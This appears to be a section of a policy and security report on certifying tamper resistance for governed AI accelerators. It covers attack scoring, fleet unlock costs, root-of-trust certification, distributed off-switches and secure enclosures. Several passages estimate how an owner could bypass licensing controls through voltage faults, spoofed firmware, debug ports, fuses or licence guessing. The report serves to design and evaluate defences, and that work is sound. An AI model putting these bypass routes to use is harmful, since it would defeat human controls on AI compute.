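Exploitation points measure only the effort of repeating the attack on one more device, but a regulator would want to know how much effort it would take to unlock enough accelerators to train a large model. If each one takes a week at a test bench, unlocking 10,000 takes about 192 bench-years.

| Time per accelerator | Exploitation points for time | Bench time for 10,000 |
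|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 7 days |
| 50 minutes | 0 | 11 months |
| 12 hours | 3 | 14 years |
| Just under a week | 4 | 192 years |
| 3 weeks | 6 | 575 years |
| 2 months | 8 | 1,670 years |

A 50-minute attack needs fifty times as much bench time as a one-minute attack, but both score zero. Lengthening an attack from 12 hours to a week adds 178 bench-years across 10,000 accelerators but only one point to the score.

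Even 192 bench-years of work may be feasible, because an owner can run many benches at once. A hundred benches would finish in just under two years. If each bench costs 200,000 euros, the upper limit for specialised equipment, and each expert operator costs 150,000 euros a year, the total is about 49 million euros. That is about 4,900 euros per accelerator, less than a tenth of its price.

The true figure could be lower, because ENISA assumes that the person repeating an attack is working from a script for the first time. An operator on the five-hundredth chip would be much faster and would probably have automated part of the work.

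The owner may lose more from the delay than from paying for the benches. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. With a hundred benches, the average chip would wait almost a year for its turn. Three hundred benches would finish the work in under eight months, for an extra 4,000 euros per chip.

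If all 10,000 accelerators held the same secret key, the owner would have to extract it only once. In the earlier comparison of shared and separate keys, sharing the key lowered the score by 12 points. Here it would cut the bench time from 192 years to the time needed for one extraction.

### A known attack that still passes

A chip can pass AVA_VAN.5 even if the laboratory has found a way to break it, as long as the attack scores at least 31. Here is a hypothetical attack that scores 31.

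| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over one month: 5 | Under one week: 4 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts: 7 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 5 | Specialised: 4 |
| Subtotal | 19 | 12 |

Four experts working for three months would cost 150,000 euros at the same rate of pay. With a 500,000-euro instrument and nine accelerators, devising the attack would cost about 1.2 million euros. Repeating it on 10,000 chips would take the 192 bench-years already calculated, so the whole project would cost around 50 million euros, compared with 600 million for the fleet itself.

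Two of the 31 points are for restricted information, which may be no obstacle to the owner. A customer that buys thousands of accelerators may well have signed the non-disclosure agreement that gives access to it. The laboratory would still award the points, because they depend on how the maker controls the information and not on who the attacker is. Without them, the attack would score 29 and the chip would fail.

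The highest band also has no upper limit, so a chip whose easiest known attack scores 31 gets the same AVA_VAN.5 rating as one whose easiest known attack scores 50. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), a paper on smartcard chips, argues that a certifier can class a chip as extremely secure if the only attack on it would cost hundreds of millions of euros. A buyer can't tell from the certificate alone whether a chip comes close to that standard, because a chip that a team could break for about a million euros might have the same rating.

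### Which attackers does a High rating cover?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) divides attackers on governance features into three tiers. The last column of the table compares these tiers with what a laboratory establishes when it rates a chip High.

| Attacker | Likely methods | What a High rating establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actors avoiding licence costs or reporting | Modified firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | The laboratory found no attack on the TOE below 31 points; disguised workloads may be outside the TOE |
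| Well-resourced non-state groups | Power analysis, electromagnetic measurements, voltage faults | Known versions of these attacks score at least 31 on this chip |
| Nation states | Circuit editing, microprobing, full reverse engineering, tampering with the supply chain | A minimum effort that a state can probably afford |

A High rating is an improvement for the first two groups. The voltage attacks on Nvidia's Tegra and AMD's Epyc processors scored about 18, so a chip with either weakness couldn't have received a High rating.

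Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) sets the more demanding goal of preventing the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. His main adversary is a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret project with a $1 billion budget and considerable hardware expertise. The 31-point attack would cost about 6 per cent of that budget. A High rating therefore doesn't show that a chip meets his goal, although a particular chip might. His design would put thousands of separate locks on each chip, which would multiply the attacker's work on every accelerator.

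Petrie also considers a harder case, in which a state openly tries to unlock chips it possesses. The state may have helped design or manufacture them, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

Ansari argues that physical attacks by states "do not scale", because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible. A rough calculation leaves room for doubt. If every bench in the week-long attack needed a focused ion beam costing two million euros, a hundred benches and their operators would cost about 229 million euros, or 23,000 euros per accelerator, which is less than half the price of the chip. Staffing may be the bigger obstacle, since ENISA notes that only a few experienced people can operate bespoke equipment. The edited chips would also have to survive.

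How much attackers mind being caught also matters. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a classification with three situations: minimally adversarial, where attackers spend little and are anxious to avoid discovery; covertly adversarial, where they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden; and openly adversarial, where they spend heavily and don't care who finds out. ENISA's table has no column for the traces an attack leaves, but a cheap attack that cuts a hole in every package could be useless to an owner who expects inspectors and still be acceptable to one who has expelled them.

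Ansari therefore suggests separate standards. For commercial actors and non-state groups, breaking the feature should cost more than complying with the rules. For states, an attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, an approach modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. This works only while inspectors have access. Petrie and Aarne accept evidence of tampering for checking how a chip has been used. But for a guarantee about future use that must hold against an openly hostile owner, they want the chip to disable itself when someone tampers with it.

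Ansari sees supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design or manufacturing could affect an entire production run. The attack score barely reflects this risk. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If someone had altered one chip in a hundred, inspectors would need to examine about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. At 60,000 euros each, the sample would cost 18 million euros. If every chip had the backdoor, inspectors would need only one, but they would still have to recognise the backdoor among billions of transistors.

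### In defence of the score

ENISA doesn't claim that its points measure money, and it states that the prices in its equipment table are purchase prices and "not the cost of an attack". The method gives laboratories a common way to rate products, and each user of a certificate is supposed to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* similarly defines hardware security as freedom from unacceptable risk. A bank and an export-control agency could reasonably reach different decisions about the same 31-point chip.

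Points are also more stable than prices. A B300 server cost about four million yuan in China in late 2025 and seven million in April 2026, and in November sellers began asking for the equivalent of more than twenty million. A rating based on the cost of samples would have changed repeatedly in a year even though the chip stayed the same.

The maker can adapt part of the method through the security target. For an accelerator, the security target could state that the attacker owns thousands of the chips and is trying to run them without a licence. ENISA says that laboratories should consider the security policy in the security target when they rate access to samples. A laboratory could therefore justify treating 2,000 samples as a practical number for a large owner.

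Under the current rules, the security target can describe a fleet, but the table would still give the same points for a week's work whether the attacker had one chip to unlock or 10,000. The threshold for the highest band would also stay at 31. A regulator could set its own conditions on top of the certificate, such as a minimum score for exploitation alone.

### Putting a price on a fleet

A fleet measure could use evidence that laboratories already collect and add an estimate of what it costs to unlock each chip. One simple version is

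cost per unlocked chip = [F + N(c + dV)] / [N(1 − d)]

where F is the cost of devising the attack, N is the number of chips attacked, c is the cost of labour and equipment for each, d is the fraction destroyed and V is the value of a chip. The next table applies this to the 31-point attack, with 10,000 accelerators worth 60,000 euros each. The first row assumes instead that all the chips share the extracted key.

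| Attack | Score | Cost per unlocked chip |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key, extracted once | 19 | €120 |
| One week per chip, none destroyed | 31 | €5,000 |
| One week per chip, one in ten destroyed | 31 | €12,200 |
| One week per chip, half destroyed | 31 | €70,000 |

The last three attacks have the same score because even the most destructive uses only two samples per success on average. That would be trivial with smartcards, but with accelerators it raises the cost fourteenfold. A maker could therefore protect a fleet quite effectively by making the chip likely to break when someone opens it.

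With a price, we can also make the comparison that Ansari's standard requires. In April, a B300 cost about $56,000 more in China than in the United States. Suppose a location check made smuggled chips useless until someone broke it. A smuggler who could break it for 5,000 or 12,200 euros would still have had most of the $56,000 left for other costs and profit. At 70,000 euros, the attack would have cost more than the price difference. At November's highest asking price, the difference was about $356,000, and even the most destructive attack would have been worthwhile.

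Laboratories would have to repeat an attack more times to measure the damage rate. If they attacked 20 accelerators without destroying any, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The cost per unlocked chip would then be between 5,000 and about 16,000 euros. The test would require 1.2 million euros' worth of accelerators, though the maker could supply them at cost and might get most of them back.

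The result should cover several fleet sizes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that some violations take only a few compromised chips, while large-scale violations take many more. For 100 accelerators, the week-long attack would cost about 17,000 euros each, because the owner would spread the cost of devising it over fewer chips. If one compromised chip is enough to do harm, the relevant figure is the full 1.2 million euros.

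The amendment to the US defence bill described earlier would require the Commerce Department to make such an estimate. Any estimate would need regular updates as wages, instruments and chip prices changed. It could also be far too high if evaluators missed a software flaw that could reduce the cost per chip to almost nothing.

Money is a poor measure for a state that already owns the laboratories and values the computing power above its market price. For that attacker, an evaluator could report how many trained operators and instruments the attack would need and how many months it would take to unlock the fleet.

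## Is it enough to certify the security block inside the accelerator?

A maker could ask a laboratory to certify only the accelerator's root of trust and leave the rest of the package out of the target of evaluation (TOE). Some makers of phone chips already certify only a security block. A phone's main chip is a system-on-chip (SoC), which combines processors, graphics and other functions on one die. Some SoCs also contain a small secure element for payments and similar uses, and laboratories have tested these blocks at AVA_VAN.5, the same level as smartcard chips.

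### A smartcard chip inside a larger one

A protection profile lists security requirements for a type of product, which a maker can adopt in its own security target. Eurosmart (2023) said in a February presentation that the lack of a profile for security blocks inside SoCs had been a major barrier to their adoption. Eurosmart wrote such a profile, and BSI (2023) certified the current version, *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2023), in December 2023 under the reference BSI-CC-PP-0117-V2.

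The profile requires AVA_VAN.5 on top of the general assurance level EAL4. It also requires strict conformance to an older profile for stand-alone smartcard chips, so a block can't qualify with weaker protection just because it shares a die with other circuits. Eurosmart lists the main additions as support for memory outside the block, isolation from the rest of the SoC, root-of-trust functions, and isolation between the programs running in the block.

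The TOE typically contains a processor, memory, a random number generator, and circuits that monitor power, clock and reset signals. Its layout, wiring and timing must be fixed, in a form called a hard macro. A maker can reuse the block in another SoC if the interfaces stay the same and the same factories make it with the same process.

The SoC supplies the block's power and reset signals, and sometimes its clock. The profile therefore includes attacks that come through the SoC, such as altering the SoC's power management to disturb the block. According to the profile, an attacker may also be unable to separate the block's power use from the SoC's, which "may make an attack more difficult but does not prevent attacks". This is consistent with the earlier estimates of how much an accelerator's noise can protect a key.

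Under the existing rules, the security block may store data in unprotected external memory if it encrypts the data, detects changes and rejects old copies. An accelerator's root of trust could therefore keep encrypted licence records in HBM.

The evaluation does not cover the development of the rest of the SoC. The profile also assumes that companies handling the chip after delivery protect it until it reaches the end user. With accelerators, a large buyer might assemble its own servers, making it both one of these trusted companies and the potential attacker. The chip maker would therefore have to switch on all the protections and lock the settings before shipping.

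Finally, the profile assumes that the software running in the block handles its own data properly. A certificate for the block would therefore not cover a licensing program added later. That program would need a composite evaluation.

### What Qualcomm's certificates cover

Qualcomm has certified several generations of its Secure Processing Unit (SPU), a security block inside its Snapdragon phone chips. atsec, one of the evaluation laboratories, describes the Snapdragon 855 as the first mobile SoC to receive smartcard-equivalent certification from BSI (*Congratulating Qualcomm on CC certification of their Snapdragon 855 SOC*). The first certificate dates from 2019, and BSI renewed it in March 2023 (BSI, 2023). Details of a later model come from sec-certs' *Qualcomm Secure Processor Unit SPU270*, and details of the newest model in the table come from *Certification Report Qualcomm Secure Processor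 Unit SPU300* (Mujal, 2026).

| Security block | Phone chip | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPU230 | Snapdragon 855 | EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5 | 2019, renewed March 2023 |
| SPU270 | Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 | EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5 | January 2023 |
| SPU300 | Snapdragon 8 Gen 5 | EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5 | January 2026 |

All three claim conformance to the 2014 smartcard profile, not Eurosmart's newer one, so a maker can certify a block inside a large chip without using a profile written for such blocks.

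The evaluation boundary has varied between models. The TOE for the SPU230 included its special packaging, in which a separate memory package sits on top of the SoC. The block needs that memory to work, and it encrypts, authenticates and replay-protects the data it stores there. Mujal's list of the SPU300's main components includes the block, its firmware and its software, but no package.

The SPU230's certificate also depends on its settings. The phone maker has to enable the block and its protection against replayed data. If an accelerator's owner could change a setting like this, they could use the chip in a configuration that the certificate does not cover.

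Testing the SPU300 took 40.4 weeks of work, about three times the three months usually allowed for a new smartcard chip, and the laboratory found no exploitable vulnerabilities. Mujal reports that side-channel attacks took 54 per cent of the penetration testing and fault injection took 45 per cent, which leaves about 1 per cent for everything else, including invasive and software attacks. The evaluators may have ruled out many of those by studying the design, but an accelerator whose owner can afford to open a few chips would probably need a different mix of tests.

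These reports show that evaluators can apply the smartcard method to a small part of a complex processor. They are much weaker evidence about accelerators, because phone chips draw only a few watts and the laboratories didn't test whether the SPU could stop the rest of the chip from working.

### Lighter schemes

Two other schemes evaluate security blocks in processors, with less demanding aims. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) is the attack catalogue for one of them, which covers the roots of trust in connected devices such as sensors and household appliances. A laboratory tests each chip for a fixed time. The scheme focuses on software attacks that can spread to many devices, but the catalogue also includes voltage faults, power analysis and probing.

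PSA Certified uses its own levels, and the catalogue applies to Levels 2, 3 and 4. Its rating method is close to the smartcard one, with factors for time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment. But the smartcard table also has a factor for open samples, so a total from one scheme may not mean the same in the other. A PSA level also isn't interchangeable with the AVA_VAN level of the same number.

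The second scheme is a Common Criteria profile for dedicated security components, which are hardware with its own firmware that protects keys and identities for a larger device. An international technical community (iTC) of companies, government agencies, laboratories and academics produced it. Dedicated Security Component iTC's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2024) requires only AVA_VAN.1, the lowest level of vulnerability analysis. Evaluators work from published vulnerabilities, suggestions from the technical community, their own ideas and the output of automated tools.

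| Scheme | Product | Vulnerability analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Eurosmart's subsystem profile | Secure block inside an SoC | AVA_VAN.5 |
| PSA Certified | Root of trust in a connected device | Own levels, tested in a fixed time |
| Dedicated security component | Separate hardware and firmware for protecting keys | AVA_VAN.1 |

The voltage attacks on Nvidia's Tegra and AMD's Epyc scored about 18 points, which on ENISA's scale is enough to pass AVA_VAN.1 but not AVA_VAN.5. An accelerator with either weakness could therefore pass at the lower level, unless it failed another requirement in the profile.

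The lighter profile has an advantage outside Europe, because countries in the international Common Criteria agreement recognise certificates based on jointly developed profiles like this one. Otherwise, they recognise vulnerability analysis only up to the modest level in EAL2. BSI states that the SPU230's certificate is fully recognised under the European agreement but only up to EAL2 under the international one. A US agency that wanted accelerators to meet AVA_VAN.5 would have to decide for itself to accept European results.

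### Reading a certificate for an accelerator

A phone chip's certificate doesn't automatically carry over to an accelerator, even if their security blocks are related. BSI's report identifies one hardware revision in one SoC, with particular firmware and software versions. If Nvidia, AMD, Google or Huawei offered a certified accelerator, a buyer would need to check that the certificate named that accelerator's root of trust and the firmware it was running. A certificate for a cryptographic library or another of the company's chips would not be enough.

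OpenTitan and Caliptra are roots of trust with public source designs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra for data-centre chips. According to Ansari, Petrie and his co-authors recommend either one for the processor that would enforce rules on an accelerator. Outsiders can search the source for logical mistakes and check whether the designers included defences against faults and leakage.

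Each chip maker turns a source design such as Caliptra into its own layout, and physical attacks depend on details such as wire lengths, the power supply and where the sensors sit. Eurosmart's profile applies to a fixed layout for this reason, so ten companies that used Caliptra in ten chips would need ten physical evaluations, though they could share much of the design review. Each chip would also lose the points that the smartcard table gives for confidential design information.

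### Who makes the engines obey?

The main objection to certifying only the root of trust is that an accelerator's owner may be able to disconnect it after it refuses a licence and keep using the compute engines, which are outside it. The licence would then have failed even though every key was safe. In a phone, an attacker gains little by disconnecting the secure block, because it holds the payment keys and the phone can't make payments without them.

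The owner could attack the block's stop signal by changing the voltage on the wire that carries it, or by loading firmware that makes the power controller ignore it. There may also be a fuse that sets whether the engines need permission to run, perhaps because the maker sells the same die without licensing in some countries, and the owner could attack that fuse. The owner might also get around the block through the test connections that factories use to run the engines before the licensing system is active.

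Eurosmart's profile covers little of this. The profile aims to protect the block's data and the services it provides to its own software. Under the profile, the block should not depend on the rest of the SoC for its security, and a maker that introduces such a dependency has to describe it and add requirements. Licensing also creates a dependency in the other direction, because the compute engines have to obey the block, but the profile does not require them to.

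PSA Certified addresses the problem more directly. GlobalPlatform lists attacks on the connection between a trusted subsystem and the secure software around it, including probing the connection, altering its messages and replacing the subsystem. Evaluators could use the same list for the connection between an accelerator's root of trust and its power controller. When both are on one die, physically replacing the root of trust would be very hard, but firmware that imitated its messages might have the same effect.

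One possible answer is to make the engines depend on a secret that only the block can provide, such as a key that decrypts their firmware. Pay-television companies used smartcards in a similar way to supply the changing keys that decrypt a broadcast. Pirates captured the keys that a legitimate card released and sent them to other viewers, without having to break the card. An accelerator's owner could likewise capture a decrypted copy of the firmware and try to run it without the block.

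How much the objection matters depends on the governance feature.

| Feature | What a certified block could protect | What would remain outside |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The key that signs each challenge | The servers and the delay measurements |
| Usage report | The signature on the report | The meters that count the work |
| Offline licence | The licence check and the counter | The controls that stop the engines |

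A certificate for the security block alone is best suited to location checks. The signing key is on the same die as the compute engines, so an owner can't move one without the other unless they extract the key. A remote verifier also notices when signatures stop arriving. With an offline licence, there may be no outsider watching, so the chip itself has to stop computing.

### Thousands of locks instead of one

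Petrie's embedded off-switches avoid the long path from a central block to the engines. He proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks over the die, each responsible for an operation the chip needs to work. For example, a block might contain the switch that sends data left or right according to its address. Without permission, that switch stops working and any calculation that uses it goes wrong.

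Each block checks licences independently. It generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, usually through the chip's owner. The issuer signs the number. The block then checks the signature and adds to a local allowance. The allowance falls with each operation and starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so an old licence is useless after a restart.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, according to Petrie. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. The blocks store only the issuer's public key, which the maker builds permanently into the circuit, so side-channel attacks would reveal no secret. The circuits that carry messages between the blocks and the issuer need little protection, because a changed message would fail the signature check.

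The number of blocks is a serious obstacle for an attacker with a focused ion beam. If each edit took an hour, bypassing 10,000 blocks would take almost 14 months per chip. The edits would also have to be extremely reliable. If each one had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 10,000 worked would be about 1 in 22,000. At 99.99 per cent, it would be 37 per cent.

However, an owner attacking the chip may not need to bypass every security block. If each block controlled a separate compute engine, bypassing half of them could unlock half the engines. A block on a route that all the engines share would be much more effective. Petrie therefore recommends auditing the physical layout to check that every useful path passes through several blocks.

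Voltage faults are harder to assess. Petrie argues that an attacker would have to fault thousands of physically separate circuits, but one voltage dip can reach all the blocks on a supply rail. Suppose each block had a 0.13 per cent chance of wrongly adding to its allowance during a dip, the lowest success rate in the experiments on AMD's processors. If the chip kept running and the blocks kept their gains, an attacker would need about 7,500 dips on average to open all 10,000 blocks, or about seven hours at 1,100 dips an hour.

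If a failed attempt restarted the chip, all the allowances would return to zero and the attack would be hopeless. Petrie suggests adding a detector that resets a block's allowance when it senses a fault, and making the blocks run their checks at different times. An evaluation would have to measure how well these defences work together, since testing a single block would not show how 10,000 blocks respond to the same dip.

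The blocks could also share a design mistake. Petrie proposes using several designs in each chip, including one without cryptography. In that design, each block holds 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows, and each licence reveals 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years, old licences might have revealed half the bits. Petrie estimates that forging a licence would then take about 2²⁵ guesses, or about a year at one guess a second.

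That estimate is probably too high if the owner can request a new challenge after every guess, because some challenges would happen to involve mostly bits the owner already knows. The owner knows half of the bits and would guess half of the others correctly, so each of the 50 answers has a 75 per cent chance of being right. The chance of passing is then 0.75⁵⁰, which means about 1.8 million attempts on average, or about three weeks at one a second. The maker could restore much of the margin by limiting how often a block issues challenges.

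The design has a more basic weakness for an evaluator. Ansari points out that each block is exposed on the surface of the chip and that no single tamper-proof boundary surrounds them all. Eurosmart's profile treats the target of evaluation as one compact block. It acknowledges that a maker may distribute a secure subsystem across the SoC, but leaves the maker to write the additional requirements for that case. The standard smartcard route therefore lacks ready-made requirements for off-switches spread across a chip.

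Off-switches also depend on the issuer keeping its central private key secure. Anyone who stole that key could unlock chips without touching their circuits. Petrie recommends keeping such keys in certified hardware security modules and requiring several organisations to approve their use. Existing evaluation methods suit these modules well, since they are small devices whose main job is to protect keys.

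No such accelerator exists yet. According to research that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips with built-in metering, and it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. Adapting the existing performance counters would be cheaper, but Ansari considers it the weakest option against an owner who attacks the chip.

### What the target of evaluation would have to include

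If a licence must stop the chip, the TOE has to extend from the licence check to the engines. The next table compares this larger TOE with the boundary in Eurosmart's profile.

| Part of the accelerator | What an attacker might achieve there | Covered by Eurosmart's profile? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence counter and signature check | Reuse or forge a licence | Yes, if they are in the block's evaluated hardware or software |
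| Licensing program added later | Make the program accept a bad licence | Only after a composite evaluation |
| Controls for power, clocks and data routes | Keep the engines running after a refusal | No |
| Firmware in other controllers | Ignore or reverse an order to stop | No |
| Fuses outside the block | Switch off the need for permission | No |
| Meters among the engines | Make the chip undercount its work | No |
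| Test and debug connections | Start the engines directly | Only as a way to attack the block |

The security target should describe what the whole accelerator must do. If it only required the root of trust to reject expired licences, a maker could pass with a root of trust that the engines ignore. It would be better to require that the accelerator can't perform more than a stated amount of computation without a valid licence. Evaluators could then choose whichever attack seems easiest, including one that doesn't target the root of trust.

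Even so, a laboratory doesn't have to test every transistor in the engines. The maker could give evaluators the circuit design and show which gates the root of trust controls. The evaluators could use software to remove those gates from the design and search for any remaining path that allows useful computation. They would then attack the gates on real chips, along with the controllers and fuses that can override them. A few strong gates on routes that every calculation uses would be easier to examine than thousands of wires to individual engines.

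If the block had already passed on its own, the evaluators could reuse those results, as in composite evaluation. They would still have to test the block in the accelerator, because the accelerator's power supply and clock could give attackers new ways to disturb it. Reuse would also save less work than it does for smartcards if the maker moved to a new manufacturing process with every generation. The block's layout would change each time, and under Eurosmart's conditions the earlier physical results would not carry over.

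## Can the enclosure around the accelerator be rated instead?

A single sealed box could protect the root of trust, the compute engines and the wiring between them, and a maker might be able to reuse it when the chip inside moved to a new manufacturing process. European certifiers already have a separate method for such products, which they call "hardware devices with security boxes". It covers payment terminals, smart meters, hardware security modules (HSMs) and tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. The tachograph is the most similar to a governed accelerator, because its owner, the haulier, may want it to record false hours.

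### The security-box table

The JIL Embedded Devices Subgroup (JEDS) maintains the method with help from industry, as JHAS does for smartcards. The rating tables in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) build on earlier ones for payment terminals. The EUCC version is ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which the ECCG endorsed on the same day as the smartcard draft. The published copies of both carry a notice that the Commission had not yet adopted them.

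| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Up to one day | 1 | 2 |
| | Up to one week | 2 | 3 |
| | Up to one month | 3 | 4 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 7 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 1 | 1 |
| | Expert | 2 | 3 |
| | Experts in several fields | 5 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
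| | Sensitive | 3 | 4 |
| Samples | Non-functional | 1 | 1 |
| | Functional | 2 | 2 |
| | Fully operational | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Several types of bespoke tool | 7 | 8 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (no risk of detection) | 0 | 0 |
| | Easy (needs under an hour) | 1 | 1 |
| | Moderate (needs under a day) | 2 | 3 |
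| | Difficult (needs a week or more) | 4 | 5 |
| | None (too short for the attack) | Not exploitable | Not exploitable |

A non-functional sample lacks the final firmware but is adequate for studying the mechanics or supplying spare parts. A functional sample has the firmware but no real keys, and a fully operational one would work in the field. The points are for a single device. Evaluators multiply them by 1.5 for two devices, by 2 for three or four, by 4 for five to ten, and by 5 for more than ten.

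The window-of-opportunity column reflects the risk that someone will notice the attacker at work. ENISA's smartcard table has no such column, and the two tables also differ in other ways that matter for accelerators.

| | Security box | Smartcard |
|---|---|---|
| Expert in both phases | 5 points | 9 points |
| Most secret design information, identification | 3 points | 9 points |
| Nine fully operational samples, identification | 16 points | 0 points |
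| Focused ion beam | Specialised | Specialised or bespoke |
| 3D X-ray machine | Bespoke | Specialised |
| Score for Basic | 14–15.5 | 16–20 |
| Score for Enhanced-Basic | 16–24.5 | 21–24 |
| Score for Moderate | 25–34.5 | 25–30 |
| Score for High | 35 and above | 31 and above |

The rules for boxes give sixteen points for nine samples, which is closer to what nine accelerators would cost a small group, though it overstates the chip's resistance if the attacker already owns thousands. A maker that published its design would also lose fewer points than under the smartcard rules. But scores from the two sets of rules aren't interchangeable, since a 31 is High for a smartcard and only Moderate for a box.

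### Scoring an attack on a mesh

Many security boxes contain a mesh, a long conductive track that runs through the cover. If someone breaks or bridges the track, a monitoring circuit raises an alarm. ENISA lists attacks on meshes, sensors, resins and batteries, and gives hints for rating them but no worked scores. For meshes, it notes that an attacker who spends longer studying the layout is more likely to succeed, and that the risk of an alarm rises if the tracks and the insulation have a similar composition.

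Suppose an accelerator's owner wants to get through a mesh to reach a wire on the board that can stop the compute engines. An expert with public information and specialised tools takes more than a month to devise the attack, using four non-functional boxes and one working accelerator. Another expert needs two weeks to repeat it. The table scores this example under both methods.

| Factor | Box, identification | Box, exploitation | Smartcard, identification | Smartcard, exploitation |
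|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Expertise | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | No such factor | No such factor |
| Subtotal | 16 | 15 | 13 | 14 |

The totals are 31 and 27, both Moderate. The window for exploitation scores zero because owners can work on their own accelerators undisturbed. If guards or cameras made two weeks of work risky, the window would be difficult and add five points. This would raise the box's score to 36, which is High, without any change to the box itself.

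### Three kinds of enclosure

Petrie and Aarne propose putting the accelerator in an enclosure with a guarantee processor, a separate chip that monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules. They call the combination FlexHEG, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, and consider three types of enclosure.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. The simplest version uses seals and cameras, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends developing for accelerators already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data centres would take two to ten person-years. Some older seals have reportedly failed, but Petrie and Aarne think an owner would struggle to open a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

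A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts to tampering without an inspector. Its sensors measure the resistance or capacitance of a mesh, and may also detect light, radiation or sudden changes in temperature. The enclosure can erase the keys to protect secrets, but to prevent unlicensed computing it has to disable the accelerator permanently, for example by discharging capacitors through the chip. That could work on existing chip designs, whereas destroying the chip with thousands of built-in antifuses (links that a high voltage permanently connects) would require a new design.

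In April 2025, only four devices on the market, sold by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest physical security rating under FIPS 140, the North American standard. Researchers had broken an older IBM device but had not publicly broken any of these four. Petrie and Aarne still expect that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

The third type generates a key from the enclosure. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) describes a foil with two layers of electrodes between two layers of shielding. Small manufacturing differences give each foil its own pattern of capacitances, known as a physically unclonable function (PUF). At start-up, a circuit measures the pattern and turns it into a key that decrypts the device's other secrets. Drilling through the foil changes the capacitances, so the circuit can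 no longer produce the key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this protects the device even when the power is off.

Measuring the foil can take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks on a running device, so the enclosure also needs sensors that react within milliseconds. The key must unlock something the accelerator can't run without. If that were firmware shared by every chip, one employee of the manufacturer could leak it and let every chip run without the key.

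### Chip, tray, rack or room

The boundary could enclose one chip, an accelerator board, a server tray or a whole rack. A small boundary leaves less surface to attack but has to fit each chip closely. A box with standard tray or rack dimensions would be quicker to develop and could hold different accelerators.

But one breach of a large enclosure gives access to everything inside. If each box took two weeks (80 working hours) to open, the owner would need about 385 person-years to open 10,000 individually enclosed accelerators. If each box instead held a rack of 72 accelerators and took just as long to open, the attack score would be the same, but the owner would need only a little over five person-years.

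The boundary can extend to the whole building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) combines shielded racks with a secure building and entrances that admit one person at a time. These measures protect AI models from theft by outsiders, but they restrain the accelerators' owner only if someone else controls the building.

### Getting a kilowatt out

An enclosure can pass between the chip and its cold plate, or surround both. In the first case nearly all the heat must cross it. The temperature difference across a layer is

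ΔT = P × t/(k × A)

where P is the heat in watts, t the thickness, k the thermal conductivity and A the area. If Blackwell Ultra's 1,400 watts passed through a plastic foil 0.1 millimetres thick, over 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, the difference would be about 290 degrees at a typical conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree. A foil that conducted ten times as well would still add 29 degrees. A polymer mesh designed for a payment terminal therefore can't simply go under a cold plate.

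If the enclosure surrounds the cold plate, coolant has to cross the boundary. Water that warms by 10 degrees can carry away 1,400 watts at 2 litres a minute, through a pipe less than a centimetre wide. To remove the same heat, air that warms by 20 degrees would have to flow at nearly 60 litres a second, which requires an opening of about 120 square centimetres if the air moves at 5 metres a second. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling such openings with metal foam, so that a tool has no straight path in. For liquid cooling, they suggest keeping the coolant in a closed loop within the enclosure, with a heat exchanger at its wall.

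### Cables

Putting the voltage regulators inside the enclosure reduces the current that has to cross its boundary. A chip running at one volt needs more than a thousand amperes, but a 50-volt cable supplying the regulators has to carry only 28. The attacker also loses direct access to the chip's supply rails, which the voltage attacks on Tegra and Epyc required. Power analysis from outside the enclosure remains possible, but ENISA notes that the attacker then has to measure at an external connection.

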